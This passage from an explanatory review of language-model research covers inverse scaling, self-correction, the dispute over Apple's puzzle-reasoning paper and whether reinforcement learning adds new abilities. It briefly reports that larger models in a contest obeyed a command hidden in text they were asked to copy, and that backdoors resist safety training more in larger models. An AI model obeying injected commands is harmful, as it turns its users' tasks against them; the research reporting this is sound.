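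The contest's main conclusion, that making models larger may not by itself improve performance on some tasks, has therefore held up. But the evidence is against assuming that a decline on a particular task will continue in models larger than those tested.

### Prompting a model to correct itself

The best-known claim about self-correction comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied *intrinsic* self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer is right. They asked each model a question, asked it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again.

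Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues showed that those gains depended on the answer key, which the experimenters had used to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct. The table shows percentages of correct answers on school maths problems and common-sense questions:

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
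| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key prevented the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Without it, the models could not identify which of their answers were wrong. Llama-2 did worst, with its accuracy on the maths problems falling from 62% to 36.5%. There is less evidence about the stronger models, because Huang and colleagues tested them on only 200 questions per set, and GPT-4 answered four fewer common-sense questions correctly.

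Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction were due to a poor first prompt. In one earlier study, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the later prompts made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that instruction in the first prompt, the first answers covered 82% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced this to 75%.

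This was good evidence about prompting the models of 2023. The paper's title includes the word "yet", its conclusion is about "current" models, and it allows that self-correction might work for other purposes, such as changing the style of a response. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no earlier work in which prompting alone had succeeded on general tasks, but it did find that large-scale fine-tuning made self-correction possible.

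### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether training could change the result. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each of a set of competition maths problems. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After the training, it rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The training also reduced the share of all problems on which the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The training used an answer key, but the model had no access to one during the test.

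Whether a model learned to correct itself depended on how it was trained. Reinforcement learning on single attempts improved the first answer, but the second was still 2.4 points worse than the first. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections helped little, because the model either learned to change almost nothing or learned to fix the original model's errors but not the errors it made after training. Kumar and colleagues succeeded by training in two stages. They trained the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first close to the original model's, and then added a reward for turning wrong answers into right ones.

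Huang and colleagues asked that future work compare self-correction with simply taking more samples, and Kumar and colleagues made that comparison. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 for corrections instead raised it by 10.5 points.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied the idea to mathematical proofs. When they only prompted their model to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They then trained it with rewards for accurate self-assessment as well as for good proofs, after which its proofs improved over successive rounds of self-review. With much more computation, the same model, writing and checking its own proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored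 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

A separate experiment suggests that some older models already had part of the ability to correct their own errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. But when Tsui presented models' real errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Lack of knowledge may explain many of the errors they missed.

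Signs that a model is reflecting on its work are also poor evidence that it is correcting mistakes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar reflection in the base model, and more of it did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first and final answers of eight reasoning models and found that the models rechecked their work more on easy problems than on hard ones.

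### Prompting newer models

Simply prompting a model to correct its own answers now gives mixed results. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried this on five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, and the models' combined results improved on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on 99% of turns and did worse.

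Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, also found losses in accuracy among 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some of these models, such as Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so even this September 2026 study partly describes older models.

Zhang also shows why a better model can appear worse at self-correction. Suppose two models review their answers equally well, each fixing 40% of its wrong answers and spoiling 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses 2.75 because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil.

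The general claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback is thus false. For many models, though, being asked to reconsider still often does not help.

### When a result carries over to larger models

Results at several sizes are better evidence than a failure at one, because a single result does not show whether performance rises or falls with size. But the contest's models spanned more than five orders of magnitude of training computation, and many of its trends still reversed on a model trained with only five times more than the largest of them. A trend is more reliable when we also know its cause.

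McKenzie and colleagues used their proposed causes in this way. When an easier task or misleading examples distracted a model, they expected performance to recover once models could do the real task. They were less sure about tasks where the prompt conflicts with memorised text, such as Memo Trap. A larger model might learn when to follow the prompt, but it might also become more likely to repeat its training text. A proof is the most reliable explanation. For example, the exclusive-or theorem applies to a single layer of any size, so there is no need to test larger ones.

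For a trend to carry over to later models, the training method must also stay the same. Models from 2023 were a poor guide to self-correction in later models because developers later rewarded it directly. A change in training can also make a failure worse. In two model series in the contest, fine-tuning meant to make models more helpful or better at following instructions strengthened the inverse trend on Resisting Correction. A new model usually differs from an old one in size, data and training at once, so there may be no trend to extend. The only way to find out whether the new model still fails is to run the test again.

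### Problems that grow with size

A method's success on a small model is no more reliable than its failure as a guide to how it will work on larger ones. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a tenfold increase in size led models to memorise roughly 19% more of their training data, which can include private information. Safety training can also be less effective at removing a backdoor from a larger model.

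Prompt Injection shows that an improving trend can reverse. The smallest models in the contest could not do the copying task. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, when models could copy the sentence as the examples showed. Beyond that, performance got worse in every series, as models became better at following instructions and began to obey the command hidden in the sentence. A developer who had tested models only up to that point would have seen steady improvement and no sign of the security problem in larger ones.

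## How much can a small or faulty test show?

Rerunning a test on a newer model helps only if the test can tell success from failure. A test with too few trials can miss a method that works some of the time. A faulty test can produce *false negatives*, which are recorded failures of a method that can succeed. A 2025 paper by Apple researchers on how language models solve puzzles led to a dispute over both kinds of error.

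### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a method fails in all *n* independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures in a row | 3/*n* | Exact upper limit |
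|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 29 | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Ten straight failures are compatible with a method that works a quarter of the time. Ruling out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. A 10% success rate can still be very useful, for example when a program can check the answers, since 29 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one right answer for the program to find.

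The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated attempts at one problem may provide little evidence about other problems. Suppose a team makes 30 attempts at each of 10 problems, and the model solves any given problem either always or never. If all 300 attempts fail, they provide no more information than one attempt at each problem would. The upper limit on the share of such problems that the model can solve is therefore 26%, not the 1% that the formula would give for 300 independent trials.

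In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The model worked one step at a time, and a vote among several answers decided each step. With 15 checkers of each colour, all 50 runs failed, which puts an upper limit of about 6% on the success rate. With 16 of each colour, a longer puzzle, 96% of runs succeeded. At a few hard steps, the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, so more runs or votes mostly repeat the error, and the system fails almost every time on a puzzle that includes such a step.

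### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once problems become complex enough. The tests used puzzles because a puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules. The last column of the table gives roughly the size at which one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, stopped succeeding.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Collapse |
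|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
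| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

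On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored near zero on large ones, even when Shojaee and colleagues gave credit for one success in several attempts (pass@k). The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but wrote less as they neared the size at which their scores collapsed, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

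With 25 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 11%. The failures also continued at larger sizes and occurred in several models, so the small number of attempts is a lesser weakness than the narrow range of problems. Each size of Tower of Hanoi is a single problem with a fixed start and finish, and the other puzzles were also set up in a standard way. The evidence about reasoning in general therefore comes from four puzzles, however many attempts the models made.

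In another experiment, the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, the method was the standard recursive algorithm, which moves all the disks but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the rest on top of it. To rule out the objection that models already know this algorithm, the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping. But the method given for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the second experiment did not test whether models can carry out known steps.

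### Unsolvable puzzles and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a critique written mostly by Claude Opus, appeared within days. Its most damaging point is that some of the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The team used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but that boat cannot get six or more pairs across. A model that correctly answered that such a puzzle had no solution would have scored zero.

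Lawsen also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a harder task than the one being scored.

The third objection was that some answers were too long for the output limit. Listing the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, at about 10 tokens per move, so a failure at 13 disks with a limit of 64,000 tokens shows nothing about reasoning.

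Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They replied that the failures began at much smaller sizes, with three pairs in River Crossing and seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. Solving Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. In the corrected text, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the output limit, and argues that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had.

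The early errors show that the limit was not the main cause, but not that reasoning collapsed, because small random slips would look much the same. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, whether the puzzle needs 255 moves or 1,023. It would finish the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. But a constant error rate does not fully explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

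Some models do stop because the answer would be too long. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on Tower of Hanoi by whether the model abandoned the task and gave length as the reason. Such answers made up 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models that Apple studied most closely. For four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini, the share ranged from 5% to 42%, so most of their failures were ordinary errors. The classification is rough. When people checked a sample of 50 answers, they found that the automatic judges had wrongly flagged about a fifth of the answers that didn't give length as a reason and missed a fifth of those that did.

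A model that gives up might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. With seven disks, the share of answers with such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30.

Their own test also repeats the fault that Lawsen described. They estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move in the requested format, so a 12-disk answer would take about 102,000 tokens, which is more than those models' limit of 64,000.

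### A program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of a list of moves. The list would have 32,767 moves and take over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but doesn't give a success rate or the number of trials, and admits in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for a statistically powerful test.

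People could still disagree about what even a large test of this kind shows. Standard programs for Tower of Hanoi are probably in the models' training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, so a model could reproduce one from memory. They say they wanted to know whether models can carry out a long series of logical steps, and they compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. That ability is reasonable to test, but someone who only wants the puzzle solved can run the program and bypass the limit. The successful programs also show that a model can fail to list the moves correctly and still give a correct method for generating them.

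### Replications and later systems

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making 10 attempts at each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the resulting position. This avoided long answers, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

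The results for River Crossing were very different. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-seat boat, even on the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It also reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but these follow a simple pattern. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back to fetch the next, and this repeats until everyone is over, with every actor beside their own agent throughout. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs but used a three-seat boat, where this pattern does not work, so size was a poor measure of difficulty.

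Small errors that add up over many moves could also explain the steady decline on Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli included the puzzle in their study of how such errors accumulate. They used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would not fit, and gave the models a simple rule for which disk to move. The model writes the number of the move in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. With about 200 attempts at each length, accuracy still fell towards zero as the number of moves grew, but it closely followed the curve that their theory predicts. The fit shows that the scores can be explained without assuming that the models failed to find the solution, though it doesn't prove that accumulated errors caused the decline.

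Systems that check each step have since solved much larger puzzles than those in Apple's paper. The voting system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Voting works well there because the error rate is low at every step. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any single step with up to 12 disks.

For the hard steps in Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé added a second stage. When the first answers disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system takes a vote on the move these predictions contain. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of 50 runs. The prompt contained the winning strategy, so the test measured whether the system could carry out a plan rather than discover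 one. The model had no outside tools, ran at a low reasoning setting, and is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the figure probably understates what systems could do by late 2026.

### What is left of the claim

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing at the size where the models Apple tested failed, and at much larger sizes. This refutes the general claim that reasoning models collapse on such puzzles beyond a modest size.

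Supplying the algorithm did not help early 2025 models that had to write the whole solution in one answer, but systems that apply a given strategy one step at a time and check the results get much further.

When reasoning models of that period had to write out every move of Tower of Hanoi without tools, their accuracy did fall to near zero at around eight to ten disks. Three other teams found similar declines, partly with different models and with more attempts. But the suggestion that this reflected a fundamental barrier to reasoning never had adequate support, since accumulated small mistakes and a tendency to give up on long answers could produce the same scores.

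### One attempt per level

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) drew an even broader conclusion from less evidence. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles with five or six levels of difficulty each, and concluded that current reasoning models rely on "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies". They appear to have recorded only one outcome per model at each level of each puzzle, or about 50 per model.

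The paper's argument depends on how performance declines. It predicts a gradual decline if models follow algorithms and an abrupt one if they match patterns, and it reports abrupt declines. But each model had one attempt at each level, which it could only pass or fail, so even a very gradual decline would look abrupt. One failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. How steep the decline looks also depends on how much harder each level is than the last, and the paper defines level 5 in advance as "beyond typical LRM [large reasoning model] capacity". GPT-5 Pro had the best overall results but failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which DeepSeek V3.2 passed, and this difference could easily be chance.

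Larger tests of Tower of Hanoi found a smoother decline in accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli ran 200 attempts at each length and found gradual curves. Igbinedion and colleagues, who used 30 puzzles for each number of disks, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 92% with six disks to 74% with seven, 41% with eight and 8% with ten. Some of their percentages are impossible with 30 puzzles, so only the general shape is reliable. By Utsho and colleagues' own criterion, a smooth decline would be evidence of genuine reasoning. But the criterion is doubtful, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips can also show a steep fall.

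An even smaller test led to a claim about what networks can represent. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned T5 language model solved only one of nine Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the one with a single disk. The paper's explanation is that longer solutions require "recursive decomposition a flat mapping cannot represent". But a two-disk puzzle has only nine positions, and a network can store the right move for each, so the failure at two disks must have come from the data or the training.

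## Can reinforcement learning give a model abilities its base model lacks?

In Apple's puzzle tests, 25 failures in a row were still consistent with a success rate of up to 11%. The same problem arises in a dispute about reinforcement learning, where the tests use hundreds of attempts instead of 25. Some researchers argue that this training only makes a model more reliable at tasks its base model could already do occasionally. Others argue that it can teach the model something new. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what it means for a model to be able to do something.

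### Learning from right and wrong answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known answer or programming tasks that come with tests. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often 8 or 16. It picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
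2. The checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training algorithm calculates each solution's *advantage*. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, this is the solution's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the others become less probable.

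If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often with the problems the model most needs to learn from. All 16 solutions are wrong in 72% of rounds for a problem that the model solves on 2% of attempts, and in 99.8% of rounds for one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

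### Does one success in 128 attempts count?

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that all 128 attempts fail is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%. The model therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once.

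| Chance per attempt | At least once in 128 | At least once in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 10% |

Whether the model "can" solve a problem it gets right 2% of the time depends on whether the user can generate many answers and check them. If a program can identify a correct answer, 128 attempts are usually enough. A user who asks once and cannot check the answer will nearly always get a wrong one.

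Researchers disagree about when a problem is beyond a model's reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as within reach if any of the model's *k* attempts succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts it as out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit on that rate after 128 straight failures. The problem with a 2% success rate would probably be within reach under the first definition, but it is out of reach under the second.

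With a large *k*, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest ones it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one right answer came from valid reasoning. They also used programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes every test.

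### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The tasks covered maths, programming and questions about images. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the maths tests, and up to 1,024 on AIME.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, *k*, grew, and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. But in one batch of about 50 programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had failed.

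Longer training widened the gap. The table shows the percentage of 821 competition problems that a 7-billion-weight model solved after different amounts of training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first drop, of 0.8 points, amounts to only about seven problems. With five other training algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, slightly above the base model in three of the five cases. So short training runs left pass@256 roughly unchanged, and only the longer runs clearly reduced it.

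Pass@256 can fall while pass@1 rises because training improves the average reward, not the number of solvable problems. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigned high probability to solutions written by its trained version, but they checked this on only two problems. They limited the conclusion to "current" methods. They also found that fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its pass@k at every *k* they tested, so the limit they describe does not apply to all training.

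### An upper bound that excludes nothing

There is also a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base model. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derived how much one training step changes the score of a token *v* on average:

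η · p(v) · [(1 − p(v)) A(v) − Σ p(u) A(u)]

Here η is the learning rate, p(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, and the sum covers all the other tokens *u*. Every term is multiplied by p(v), so a token with zero probability never changes. By the same reasoning, if the base model has no chance of producing a correct solution to a problem, rewards for that problem can never teach it to produce one.

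But the chance is never exactly zero, because the conversion from scores to probabilities gives every possible text a positive probability, including a proof of any theorem that has one short enough for the model to write. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce the right reasoning. If the base model's abilities include everything it has any chance of writing, then reinforcement learning cannot add to them, because they already include every possible text.

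Some solutions do have a probability of exactly zero in tests, because of how researchers sample from the model. Yue and colleagues' main settings discard the least likely tokens at each step, which together make up about 5% of the probability. A solution that needs one of those tokens cannot appear, however many attempts the model makes, but it could appear under other settings.

Yao and colleagues make a more useful version of the argument, which is that very rare tokens appear so seldom in training that in practice they have almost no effect on it. This is true if we consider only the rewards for a single problem. But their formula treats the scores for each prompt as separate numbers, while in a real network the same weights produce the scores for every prompt. Success on easy problems can therefore make the model more likely to solve a hard problem it has never solved before.

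### Building long solutions from short ones

Wang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a problem takes several steps, the model gets each step right 30% of the time, and training on single steps raises this to 70%. If the steps are independent, their chances multiply, as in LeCun's formula:

| Steps | One attempt, before | 128 attempts, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, after |
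|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24% | 27% | 17% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.08% | 2.8% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues use the five-step case and treat the chance of success before training as zero, although the model would have about a one-in-four chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. The ten-step case is a better illustration. Training only strengthens skills the model already has, but a problem that was practically out of reach becomes solvable.

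They tried the idea on four invented systems of algebra, training models only on single operations and testing them on problems that combined two to five operations. The success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. Some individual skills got worse, which fits the fall in pass@k that Yue and colleagues observed.

### From no successes to nearly all

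Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against the claim in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence of colours.

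The starting model, which had 4 billion weights and some earlier fine-tuning, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward did not improve it, as expected, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. Sun and colleagues then trained the model for a while with partial credit for each test its program passed. This raised the share of fully correct programs to less than 1%, but that was enough for the pass/fail reward to start working. After about 450 more steps with little visible progress, performance suddenly rose, and the final model solved essentially all the test puzzles.

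If all the test puzzles were equally hard for the starting model, 12,800 failures put its success rate below about 0.02%, but not necessarily at zero. With 16 attempts on each of 48 puzzles per step, those 450 steps involved about 346,000 attempts, far more than the test of the starting model. So no experiment, including this one, can show that training created a solution with no prior probability. This experiment does show that a model can go from no successes in 128 attempts to almost no failures without seeing a worked solution from a person or a stronger model.

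The method did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit raised the number of tests passed but the model never wrote a fully correct program. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model on programs that simulate bouncing balls. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, up from almost none, but still failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

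Where partial credit is not available, a few worked examples can have a similar effect. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave models with 7 to 8 billion weights a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the trained version solved 226. Some of these gains are probably luck, since the starting model would also have solved a few with 256 fresh attempts. The trained models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The combined method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the stronger model's solutions supplied new information, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

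### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself. The NVIDIA team periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one, so the model could keep changing. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

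Both sides of the dispute expect higher pass@1, so these figures do not settle it. The starting model had also already learned from a stronger one. ProRL, a related NVIDIA paper, bears more directly on the question. According to Sun and colleagues, it found that prolonged training extended what a model could solve on tasks where the starting model did badly, especially puzzles with shapes made of letters.

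The difficulty of the training problems may matter more than the length of training. In most experiments, nobody knows what the base model saw during pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training models with 100 million weights from scratch. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the earlier study.) They pretrained the models on computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

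On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problem lengths it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42 percentage points. The base model usually failed these training problems but sometimes solved them. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well.

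The base model also needed some prior training on the subject matter. When the researchers moved the same arithmetic to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, reinforcement learning failed if the new setting had made up 0.1% or less of the original training text. With 1%, it worked even on the longest problems.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the two sides, because earlier studies that found no gain used familiar maths and programming problems. This explains some of the disagreement, since a model that already solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts has little room to improve by that measure. But the 7-billion-weight base model in Yue and colleagues' study failed to solve 31% of the competition problems even after 256 attempts, and ordinary training did not reduce that share. Improvement therefore requires training problems of suitable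 difficulty as well as room to improve.

### Evidence from autumn 2026

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-weight base model got wrong and its trained version got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

This test was easy for the base model to pass. It had failed each problem once, when it always chose the most probable token, but with random sampling it solved them on 23.5% of attempts. Even for problems of this kind, solving 29 out of 29 doesn't rule out that up to about 10% are beyond the base model's reach.

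Du and colleagues also found that much of the early gain came from better formatting. In a related model, brief training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format to 40.8%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a 4-billion-weight base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, the program used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1:

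| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.3 | 61.4 |
| Base with about 4% of tokens replaced | 18.4 | 67.5 |

(The pass@256 figures come from a separate, larger run.)

Each replaced token affects everything the base model writes after it, and the solutions became almost twice as long, so we can't conclude that training adds only 4% of the skill. Simply making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, but the rest depended on choosing the right word at the right point. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model pauses to check its work, accuracy fell by more than half.

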